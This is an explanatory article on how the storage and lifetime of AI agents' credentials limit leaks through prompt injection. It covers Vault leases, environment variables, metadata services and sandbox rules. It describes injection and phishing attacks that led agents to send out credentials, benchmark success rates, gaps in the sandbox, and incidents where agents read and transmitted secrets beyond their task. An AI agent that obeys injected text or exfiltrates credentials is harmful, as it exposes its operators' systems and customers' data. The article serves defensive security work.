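# Where AI Agents' Credentials Are Kept and How Long They Last: Limits on What Prompt Injection Can Leak

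## How an AI agent is made to leak a credential

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The actions are tool calls, such as shell commands, web requests and database queries. Many of them need a credential, which is a value that proves the right to use a service, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a signing key. A coding agent needs one credential to push code to GitHub and another to query a database. The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, and that text can steer it into giving a credential away.

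What an attacker gains depends largely on where the credential is kept and how long it stays valid, both of which people decide before the agent starts. The credential can be kept in the agent's own environment, in a vault that lends it out for a limited time, in a proxy that adds it to each outgoing request, or in a separate server that runs the tool. It can stay valid for a few minutes, indefinitely, or any length of time in between.

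Credentials differ in what the program sends over the network. With a bearer token, the program sends the token itself with every request, and the service checks only that the token is genuine, so anyone who holds a copy can use it. Most API keys work this way, and in practice so do passwords. With a signing key, the program keeps the key and sends a signature computed over one particular request. An eavesdropper who captures the request gets a signature that is valid only for that request. Signing therefore helps against someone who watches the traffic, but not against someone who can read the file that holds the key, because a copied key can sign any request.

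Operators often run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine that limits access to outside files and the network. But any command the agent runs can usually access a credential that the operator has stored inside the sandbox.

The software developer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on large language models. An attacker gets instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them. In a direct injection, the instructions arrive as the user's own message. In an indirect one, they are inside something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email, a source file, or the output of a tool. The model receives all of this as text, with no reliable way to distinguish the instructions the user authorized. If the instructions are to send data somewhere the attacker can read it, the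 result is exfiltration.

### Why trusting the program no longer works

Companies have long protected credentials by choosing which programs to trust with them. In ordinary software, only a secrets manager and a handful of trusted processes ever hold the secret, according to Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Engineers can trust these processes because they can check in advance what the code does. A payroll program that loads a database password will use it to open the database, because its code includes that step and no step that mails the password to anyone. Hostile input does sometimes make a program do something it wasn't written to do. In SQL injection, for example, text from a web form runs as a database command. But this is a bug that programmers can fix once they find it.

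An agent has no fixed list of steps to check. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explains that traditional software follows predetermined code paths, while the agent generates its actions from context and goals, so odd instructions in a project's README file may influence what it does. People use agents because of this flexibility, and no patch can remove it without removing the agent's usefulness. Anyone who writes text that the agent reads therefore gains some influence over the program that holds the secret. Telling the model to keep the secret does not solve this problem, because a language model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point", as Kenney and colleagues conclude.

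### Five stages of exposure

Kenney and colleagues, who work at the company Corvic AI, break the problem into a chain of five stages.

The first step is *introduction*, in which a reusable secret enters through a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, or the configuration of an MCP server (a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol). Kenney and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which detected 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024, though some may no longer have worked.

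The credential is then copied from place to place (*propagation*), often before the agent has made an authenticated request. One pasted key can end up in the model's context, the conversation history, execution logs, a memory store, generated code and error messages. Most of these systems are built to retain and retrieve text, so it is hard to find every copy afterwards.

The *trigger* is the event that turns a leftover copy of a credential into an incident. Prompt injection is the best-studied trigger, but a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake by the model can have the same effect. During *execution*, the credential authorises anything within its scope, which is the set of actions and data it gives access to. This can include reading, writing, deleting, publishing, or moving on to other systems. *Persistence* is continued access after the original session. An attacker with a long-lived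 bearer token can replay it from another machine, outside the company's controls.

Where a credential is kept affects introduction and propagation, the two stages that Kenney and colleagues call "eliminable by construction". If no reusable credential enters the model's context or the agent's runtime, most of the places that would have kept a copy never receive one. How long a credential lasts affects persistence, since an expired token is useless wherever its copies are. Neither placement nor lifetime prevents the trigger, because the attacker's text still reaches the model. They also don't change what a valid credential permits during execution, which depends on its scope and on checks on individual actions.

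Kenney and colleagues say that custody of the credential cannot by itself address either execution or persistence. That is a little too strict for persistence, since an attacker who never obtained a copy has nothing to replay, and their own threat scores support this. They scored eight threats before and after moving credentials behind a boundary of the kind their employer, Corvic, sells, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for replay of long-lived tokens fell from 20 to 8. Indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but over-privileged connections fell only from 20 to 15, because a token with write access keeps that access wherever it is stored. The order of the scores is more informative than their size, because they are the researchers' own judgements about Corvic's product. The 16 probes they ran against it tested where the credential was visible, not how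 often an injected agent does harm.

### Theft and misuse

An attacker can use prompt injection to obtain a copy of an agent's credential (theft) or to make the agent use the credential on the attacker's behalf (misuse). In misuse, the attacker never sees the credential.

Suppose an agent answers customers' email for a shop and holds an API key for the shop's payment service. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to include the key in the reply. If the agent complies, the attacker has stolen the key and can issue refunds from a laptop, at any speed, long after the shop has switched the agent off. An attacker could instead instruct the agent to refund 900 euros to a certain account. If the agent complies, the shop loses the money even though the key never leaked.

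Suppose the shop moves the key out of the sandbox to a proxy that adds it to each request. The first attack fails because the agent has no key to put in an email, but the second still works because the proxy adds the key to fraudulent refund requests as well as legitimate ones. Suppose instead that the shop leaves the key in the sandbox but changes the agent's refund tool to require human approval for anything above 50 euros. That stops the 900-euro refund, but a thief with the stolen key can still call the payment service directly, bypassing the tool.

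Tricking an agent into misusing its credentials is an example of what Norm Hardy in 1988 called the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority acts on instructions from someone who lacks that authority. Misuse is usually a narrower harm than a leaked credential, since the attacker gets only what the agent's tools can do while the agent is running. But a single deletion can do serious damage, and misuse is hard to detect. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article Anthropic published in May 2026, warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

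### How often injections succeed

The same article from Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5 to 6%.

Later models have mostly improved on this, although the tests have changed too. For Claude Opus 5, released in summer 2026, Anthropic reported results on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, which has 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the attack success rate was 0.2% with a single attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test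 in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of different developers' models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results and places Anthropic's models close behind the leaders. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports one more model near the bottom.

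| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Summer 2026 | 2.6% | The Space Lab |
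| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 5.5% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 20.0% | The Space Lab |

The summer and December figures may not be comparable, since the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. The gap within the December figures is more striking. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, and an operator who uses either for an agent should plan on the injection working.

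The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and with safeguards it was still 57.1%. Browsing has since become much safer. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's May figures that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, on what appears to be the same set of 129 browser scenarios, the rate was 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The safeguards used with Opus 5 are separate programs, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks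 dangerous actions before they run.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. The rates were 3.77% and about 0.05%, according to August 2026 figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The 3.77% is consistent with the 20.0% in the table because OpenAI averaged over single attempts, while Gray Swan counted whether any of 15 attempts succeeded. Neither number is the chance that a given company suffers a breach, which depends on how often attackers try.

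### Why a low rate still calls for a limit on harm

Each injection attempt takes little effort, so an attacker can make many. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, that comes to 9.5%. The measured 5 to 6% for Opus 4.7 is lower, probably because every attempt fails in some scenarios. An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who gets 1,000 agents to each read a planted document will compromise one agent on average. The successes will tend to cluster, since wording that works on one agent is likely to work on others that run the same model.

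The same attack can work on agents from different vendors. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used one family of payloads to compromise three coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. They delivered the payloads through ordinary GitHub features such as comments.

Benchmarks of indirect injection also leave out attacks that deceive the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee ran a prompt that a colleague had sent as a phishing test, and Claude sent out the machine's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to distrust web pages does little against this kind of attack because the instruction comes from the user. Opus 5.5 resists injection well, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

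Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and notes that the likelihood has been falling while the potential damage grows with each new permission. If a model becomes ten times harder to fool but its credential opens ten times as much, the expected loss is unchanged. Training and classifiers affect what an agent tends to do, but where a credential is kept and when it expires limit what a fooled agent can leak, whether attacks succeed 0.1% or 94% of the time.

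### The running example

Imagining the same incident for each of the places where credentials can be kept lets us compare them. A developer at a small software company starts a coding agent on a task that takes 120 minutes. The agent has a GitHub token for fetching and pushing code, and the password to the live production database, which holds customers' records. Thirty minutes in, the agent reads a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that outsiders can usually file on a public project. An attacker wrote this issue and included, among the details of a supposed bug, instructions to collect all available credentials and send them to an address the attacker controls. The agent follows the instructions.

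| Time from the start of the session | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The agent starts work with both credentials |
| 30 minutes | The agent reads the poisoned issue and sends out what it can |
| 35 minutes | The attacker begins to use whatever arrived |
| 120 minutes | The session ends |
| 72 hours 30 minutes | The company revokes any static credential that leaked |

A static credential stays valid until somebody revokes or replaces it. The five-minute delay and the 72 hours from leak to revocation are assumptions that keep the arithmetic the same throughout. The injection is also assumed to succeed, which would be rare with the best current models.

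If both credentials are static and both leak, the attacker can use them for 71 hours and 55 minutes. The session ends after the first 85 minutes. For the remaining 70 and a half hours the agent is no longer running, so nothing done to it can limit the misuse. If the attacker gets no copy and can only misuse the credentials through the agent, they have at most 90 minutes, from when the agent reads the issue until the session ends.

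## Secrets in environment variables, mounted files and cloud metadata

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put it where the agent's commands can read it. Ordinary programs have received credentials this way for decades, so almost every command-line tool and database driver supports it. Operators use environment variables, files that a secret store delivers to the sandbox, credential files in a home directory, or a cloud metadata service that gives tokens to programs on request. In each case, the operating system or cloud platform decides whether to release the credential by checking which user or machine made the request. A command induced by an attacker's text runs as the same user on the same machine as the commands the developer wanted, so it can get the credential too.

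### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named piece of text that belongs to a process (a running program). Suppose a developer puts a GitHub token in a variable named GITHUB_TOKEN and starts an agent from the same terminal. The agent's process receives a copy of all the terminal's variables. When the agent runs a shell command, the shell receives a copy too, and so does each program the shell starts. If the agent runs a test suite, the tests and every third-party library they load can read the token, even if they never contact GitHub.

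One short command prints all the environment variables. Linux also exposes each process's variables in a file, which the process can open at /proc/self/environ. A process can normally read the same file for any other process that the same user runs, and the administrator can read it for every process. The file shows the variables as they were when the process started, so if a program reads its token at startup and then deletes the variable, the token usually stays readable there.

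In October 2026, an attacker exploited this with a tampered copy of Claude Code's editor extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension looked for variables whose names suggested keys, tokens or passwords and sent the attacker up to 40 of those names. It did not send the values, but the names showed which machines were worth attacking first. Because the extension ran as the user, it could have sent the values too.

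### Mounted files and home directories

Companies that run agents on servers often keep credentials in a central store, such as AWS Secrets Manager or the Secret objects of Kubernetes, a system for running containers. When a container starts, a component outside it fetches the secret and mounts it inside the container as a file, which the program reads when it needs the value. The store can control and log who fetches the secret, but it cannot control which processes in the container read the file.

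A mounted file is a little safer than an environment variable. Child processes don't inherit its contents, and an error report that lists all the environment variables won't include them. The operator can also set the file's permissions so that only one user can read it. But this keeps the secret from the agent only if the agent's commands run as a different user from the program that needs the secret, and often they don't. By default, Kubernetes mounts a token for its own API in each container, so a container can hold a credential that nobody chose to put there.

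On a developer's computer, command-line tools save credentials in the home directory. Amazon's tools keep access keys in ~/.aws/credentials, SSH keeps private keys in ~/.ssh, and GitHub's tool can keep its token in a configuration file. Many projects also have a .env file that lists passwords and keys for local use. File permissions can keep other users out, but the agent runs as the developer, so even an agent started only to fix a typo can read the keys to the company's cloud account. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "ambient authority", a term from earlier security research. A program gets all the rights of its host process, without anyone approving its access to each credential.

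A developer's machine can hold many credentials. GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of secrets in data from 6,943 machines that the Shai-Hulud 2 worm had compromised through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. There were 33,185 unique secrets, each appearing about nine times on average, and the machines averaged about 42 occurrences each.

### The cloud metadata service

A virtual machine rented from a large cloud provider can usually contact a metadata service at the address 169.254.169.254, which works only from inside the machine. The operator first assigns the machine a role with certain permissions, such as reading a particular storage bucket. When a program on the machine sends a web request to the address, the service replies with a temporary token for that role. The program needs no password, because being on the machine is proof enough. This is safer than keeping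 a key in a file, because the operator has no long-lived key to store.

Any process on the machine can request credentials from the metadata service, including a command that an injected agent runs. Containers on the machine can often do the same unless the operator blocks them. Amazon's newer version of the service requires the program to obtain a session token with a separate request first, and Google's requires a special header. These measures stop an attacker who can only trick a web application into fetching an address, but not an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because it can send whatever requests and headers the service requires. Once the credentials are in the agent's output, an attacker can generally use them from another computer until they expire, usually some hours later.

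### When a replaced credential takes effect

Companies replace (rotate) credentials regularly, and urgently after a leak. How soon the agent gets the new value depends on where it is kept.

| Placement | When the program gets the new value |
|---|---|
| Environment variable | When someone restarts the process |
| File mounted by Kubernetes | Usually within a minute or two, once the program reads the file again |
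| Credential file in a home directory | After someone rewrites the file and the tool reads it again |
| Metadata service | At the next request, since the service issues new tokens before the old ones expire |

The Kubernetes row has an exception: a single file mounted with an option called subPath does not change until the container restarts.

A stolen copy keeps working until the service that accepts the credential revokes the old value. If the service does this before the agent has the new value, the agent's work fails, so companies often let both values work for a while during a routine rotation. The stolen copy also works during that time. Environment variables tend to make the overlap longer because every process that holds the old value has to restart.

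### How one read turns into many copies

When a command prints a credential, the program that runs the agent adds the output to the model's context and sends that context to the model. If another company hosts the model, the credential leaves the operator's network even without an attacker.

The security company NordLayer found a case of this with a product that monitors AI use. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for a GitLab token, the only credential the task required. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, sending its contents to an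 external AI service each time. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

Scripts that the agent runs can also print credentials. Chen and colleagues looked for this in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP, then used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container, three times on a normal task and three times with malicious instructions planted in content that the skill processed. They supplied fake credentials through environment variables,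 configuration files and command arguments, and gave each credential a unique marker to trace any leak to its source. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

The study confirmed 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. It classified 83 of the skills as malicious and the other 437 as careless. In the careless skills, 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) came from code that printed or logged sensitive values, typically left over from debugging. A token printed on a developer's laptop screen does little harm, but when an agent runs the same code, the token enters the model's context, where an attacker can request it through an injected instruction.

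Of the 437 careless skills, 237 behaved normally on ordinary tasks but leaked when the researchers planted instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 89.6% of affected skills leak "during normal execution", unless that phrase includes leaks under attack, as it presumably does. The study also counts a skill that nobody installs the same as a popular one, so 3.1% is not the chance that a user encounters a leak.

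Agent programs usually save their conversations, so a credential in the context also ends up in a transcript. An attacker used such transcripts to break into Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker copied records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from a storage bucket that Cursor shared with a supplier. Some records still contained credentials. These affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, but they let the attacker into several of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker later used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

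### Saved permissions and public repositories

Permission prompts can create another copy of a secret. Claude Code asks for permission before running most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in the project folder, in `.claude/settings.local.json`. If the rule records the exact command, any password in the command is saved as plain text. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a saved web request with an access token in its header.

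This file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates it, the program sets Git, the version control system, to ignore it, but stores that rule in the developer's personal Git configuration rather than in the project. Other computers with a copy of the project therefore don't have the rule. Even with the rule, Git keeps tracking the file if someone has already committed it.

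The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the file in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of the copies (1,122) held at least one real secret. They contained 1,379 distinct secrets in total, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did.

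GitGuardian did a broader count of the credentials that reached GitHub in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026. It found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), and 5,343 of the credentials (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, but GitGuardian did not know why.

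Claude Code seems to have helped create or commit many of the exposed files. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories that Apiiro traced, Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the file. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people had created the files by hand and committed them, since Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it. He said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks.

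Developers also sometimes publish the file with their software. Lakera, another security company, scanned roughly 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made containers. One Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

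Developers also put credentials in the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public GitHub projects with a live password or key in such a file. Agents can also commit credentials during ordinary work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub commits overall. That comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because people who use coding agents may work on different projects or check their commits less carefully.

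One such commit led to a theft at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. The Japanese technology editor 一色 describes the incident in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*. A coding agent working in a public repository committed a credential for a private collection of customers' prompts. An automated scan caught the mistake and the company reverted the commit, but by then someone had taken the credential and downloaded the prompts. The thief searched the prompts for more credentials and tried five, all of them decoys planted by security companies. The article also cites the monitoring company Infrawatch, which found that internet-wide scanners now routinely look for files where coding agents keep credentials.

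Deleting the original file does not remove copies other people have. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 skill repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies. Only revoking the credential makes every copy useless, which is why Apiiro recommends replacing every exposed credential before cleaning up the files.

### Why model-level defences missed the phishing test

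In 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's February 2026 phishing test, Claude sent out cloud credentials stored in a home directory. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read ~/.aws/credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent. If a web page tells the agent to send a credentials file to a stranger, a classifier can flag the action because the user never asked for it. In the test, the agent's action matched the user's request, so there was no mismatch to flag. The individual steps also looked ordinary, since developers often ask agents to read configuration files and send data to servers. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

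The test shows that the model's judgement was the only thing protecting the file. Anthropic concludes that the defence has to be in the environment. A filesystem rule could have made ~/.aws unreadable, or a network rule could have blocked the outgoing request regardless of who asked for it. The test used a single prompt, so 96% is not a general success rate for phishing, and it doesn't show how many employees would run such a prompt.

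### Denying files, unsetting variables and blocking addresses

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands that can enforce such rules, but it is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can still read most of the disk, including credential files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name each file and variable they want to protect. The operating system then blocks sandboxed commands from reading the named files, and Claude Code removes the named variables before each command runs. A broader setting blocks reads from the home directory and other places with user files, which is safer because users may forget to name a file.

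These rules cover only shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and needs its own permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) also run outside it, with the user's full access. Microsoft (2026) found that in build pipelines, where agents read issues and comments from strangers, Claude Code removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but still let the file-reading tool reach them. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. An administrator can switch off both behaviours.

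Ignore files offer weaker protection, because a .gitignore entry keeps a new file out of commits but does not stop the agent from reading it. Some agents support rules about which files to avoid. Knostic, which sells a product for preventing such leaks, recommends these rules for .env files but says they are not guaranteed to work. GitLab can also reject any push that adds a file with a prohibited name. That check does not apply to changes in files Git already tracks, and a rule set for a group of projects does not apply to projects already in the group.

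Secret scanning works less well than usual on these files because many scanners search for recognisable formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. They can miss a database password inside a command if it looks like an ordinary word. Apiiro found secrets in 1,122 files. The widely used scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of them, and another scanner, TruffleHog, flagged 643. Both scanners missed the same 215 files.

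Blocking the metadata address can stop an agent from collecting the machine's tokens, but Claude Code's sandbox doesn't block it in every case. The sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy, which refuses any hostname that leads only to a local address, including the metadata address. If a command connects to the numeric address directly, whether it succeeds depends on the user's list of allowed destinations and the permission mode. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the connection can succeed unless the user has made the list strict. The hostname check also doesn't apply when traffic continues through a company's own proxy. An operator can avoid these gaps by blocking the address in a firewall outside the sandbox or by giving the machine no role, but then programs in the sandbox that rely on the role also lose their cloud access.

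All these remedies take the credential away from the agent as well as the attacker, so they work only for credentials the task doesn't require. An agent fixing a web page doesn't need the developer's AWS keys, so blocking them doesn't interfere with the work. But if the agent has to push code, the developer can't unset the GitHub token without stopping the work. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder and have a proxy insert the real token, but that moves the token to a different place.

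### What this placement costs

Keeping the credential in the agent's environment is the easiest option to set up, because it needs no extra server and developers don't have to change their tools. It also works with databases, many of which use their own protocols rather than web requests. A database driver can read a password from a variable or file and log in as usual.

Strict network isolation can remove that last advantage. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, because they ignore the settings that direct traffic through the proxy. The user can run the database client outside the sandbox, but then it has the user's full access to files and the network. A custom container with different network rules avoids this problem, but it means more work for the operator.

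Every process in the sandbox shares the secret, so the agent's commands, the test suite and a recently added library can all read the same token. The service receives only the token, so its logs can't show which process sent the request. Running each task in its own container with its own credentials reduces the sharing, but processes in the same container still share its credentials.

### The running example with credentials in the environment

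Suppose the developer in the running example starts the agent with the GitHub token in an environment variable and the production database password in the project's .env file. At minute 30, the agent reads the poisoned issue, prints its environment variables, opens the .env file and sends both secrets to the attacker. Moving the password to a file mounted from a secret store would not prevent the leak, since the agent's commands could read that file too.

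The attacker has copies of the credentials and can use them for 71 hours and 55 minutes, until the company revokes them. The GitHub token normally works from anywhere. The database password works from the attacker's computer only if the database accepts connections from the internet. If it accepts connections only from the company's network, the attacker has to send queries through the agent or find another way in.

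The attacker may get more than these two credentials. The request in the issue covered every available credential, and the developer's home directory may hold AWS keys, SSH keys and access tokens for other projects. If the agent runs on a cloud machine with a role, it can also send out a temporary token for that role. Rules that block ~/.aws, ~/.ssh and the metadata address would protect these extra credentials, provided they cover the agent's file-reading tool as well as its shell commands. They would not protect the two that the agent needs for its task. Without such rules, the company has to consider replacing every credential that the developer's account could read, unless it has records of exactly what the agent sent.

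## Vault leases, session tokens and other credentials that expire

A company that can't take a credential away from the agent can still make the credential expire. A separate system issues a new credential when the agent needs one, and that credential and any stolen copies stop working at the end of its lifetime (often written TTL, for "time to live"). The issuer may be a vault that the company runs, a cloud provider, or the service that accepts the credential. Issuers differ in how short a lifetime they allow and in whether anyone can revoke a credential before it expires.

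### A database lease from start to end

A vault is a central secret store like AWS Secrets Manager. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used one, can also create credentials on demand. For each credential it keeps a lease, which is a record that sets the credential's lifetime and renewal rules and provides a way to revoke it.

To issue database passwords, Vault needs a database account that can create and delete other users. HashiCorp recommends having Vault change that account's password straight away, so that only Vault knows it, according to HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine*. The operator then defines a Vault role, which is a template for new database users. A role for an agent that only needs to read a PostgreSQL database could look like this:

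```
vault write database/roles/agent-readonly \
    db_name=customers \
    default_ttl=1h max_ttl=24h \
    creation_statements=@readonly.sql
```

The file `readonly.sql` holds two database commands, and Vault fills in the values in braces each time:

```
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
    VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT ro TO "{{name}}";
```

The second command gives the new user the permissions of `ro`, a group that the database administrator has already set up with read access. The two lifetimes are the ones in HashiCorp's own tutorial, HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management*. A short policy then says who may use the role:

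```
path "database/creds/agent-readonly" {
    capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

A lease then goes through these steps:

1. The program that needs the password proves its identity to Vault, for example with a signed token from the company's login system.
2. Vault returns a token of its own, with one or more policies attached. In a design by Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, Vault chooses the policy from the groups that the human user belongs to, so an agent working for someone with read-only access can't get a password that allows writing.
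3. The program requests the path in the policy. Vault makes up a username and password, creates the user in the database, and returns both with a lease identifier and a duration of one hour.
4. The program logs in to the database as usual.
5. Before the hour is up, the program can send Vault the lease identifier and ask for more time. Vault won't extend the lease past 24 hours from when it issued the password.
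6. When the lease expires, or when someone revokes it, Vault deletes the database user.

Renewing a lease does not change the password. If the program in the running example renews its lease at minute 50 for another hour, a copy that the attacker stole at minute 30 also works until minute 110. The attacker can't renew the lease with the database password alone, because renewal requires a Vault token, but they benefit when the agent's program renews it. If the program requests a new lease instead, it gets a new password, and the old one expires when its original lease ends.

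Vault may also delete the database user a little late. HashiCorp promises only that users become invalid "within a reasonable time" of expiry, and if Vault can't reach the database, the user remains until it can. The `VALID UNTIL` clause partly makes up for this delay because PostgreSQL itself refuses password logins after the stated time, but it does not close connections already open.

Each lease has its own username, so the company can tell from the database's logs which session ran a query. It can also revoke one agent's lease without interrupting the others. Neither is possible when ten agents share one static password.

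### Cloud sessions, OAuth tokens and GitHub tokens

Many large services issue expiring credentials themselves. On AWS, a program with permission to use a role sends a request called AssumeRole and receives temporary keys. The keys last one hour by default and can last as little as 15 minutes, according to AWS. An administrator sets the maximum for each role, between 1 and 12 hours, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. If a program uses one role to obtain another, the new keys last at most an hour.

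OAuth is the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons. A user approves an application's access to an account, and the service gives the application an access token to send with each request. Often the service also gives it a refresh token, which the application can use only to get new access tokens. Access tokens typically last about an hour. Refresh tokens last far longer, six months in the scheme GitHub (2020) introduced for its apps.

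A GitHub App is a program that an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. To get an installation token, the app signs a request with its private key. The app can limit the token to certain repositories and permissions, such as reading and writing the code of one project. Every installation token expires after one hour.

The table compares these credentials with a Vault lease. The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Token types*, and the Microsoft figures come from *Configurable token lifetimes*, which covers Entra, Microsoft's login system for organisations.

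| Credential | Issuer | Default lifetime | Shortest lifetime | Can anyone end it early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault database lease | The company's vault | 1 hour in the example | The operator decides | Yes, one lease at a time |
| AWS role session | AWS | 1 hour | 15 minutes | An administrator can block its requests |
| Google service account access token | Google | 1 hour | 5 minutes | No |
| Google user access token | Google | 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes |
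| Microsoft Entra access token | Microsoft | 60 to 90 minutes, at random | 10 minutes | Only with clients and services that support it |
| GitHub App user access token | GitHub | 8 hours, if the app's owner has switched expiry on | 8 hours | Yes |
| GitHub App installation token | GitHub | 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes, by anyone who holds it |

Customers can't always choose the shortest token lifetime. Microsoft, for example, does not let them set token lifetimes for managed identities, the accounts Azure gives to machines. An agent on an Azure server would often use one of these accounts.

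A short-lived access token also protects little if its refresh token is stored next to it. Google's command-line tool, gcloud, receives a 60-minute access token and a long-lived refresh token when a user logs in, and Google Cloud warns that such credentials are generally accessible on the user's computer. An agent that runs as the user can read both tokens. Google accepts a refresh token only with the application's identifier and secret, but a command-line tool has to keep those on the same computer. A Microsoft refresh token works until someone revokes it or it goes unused for 90 days.

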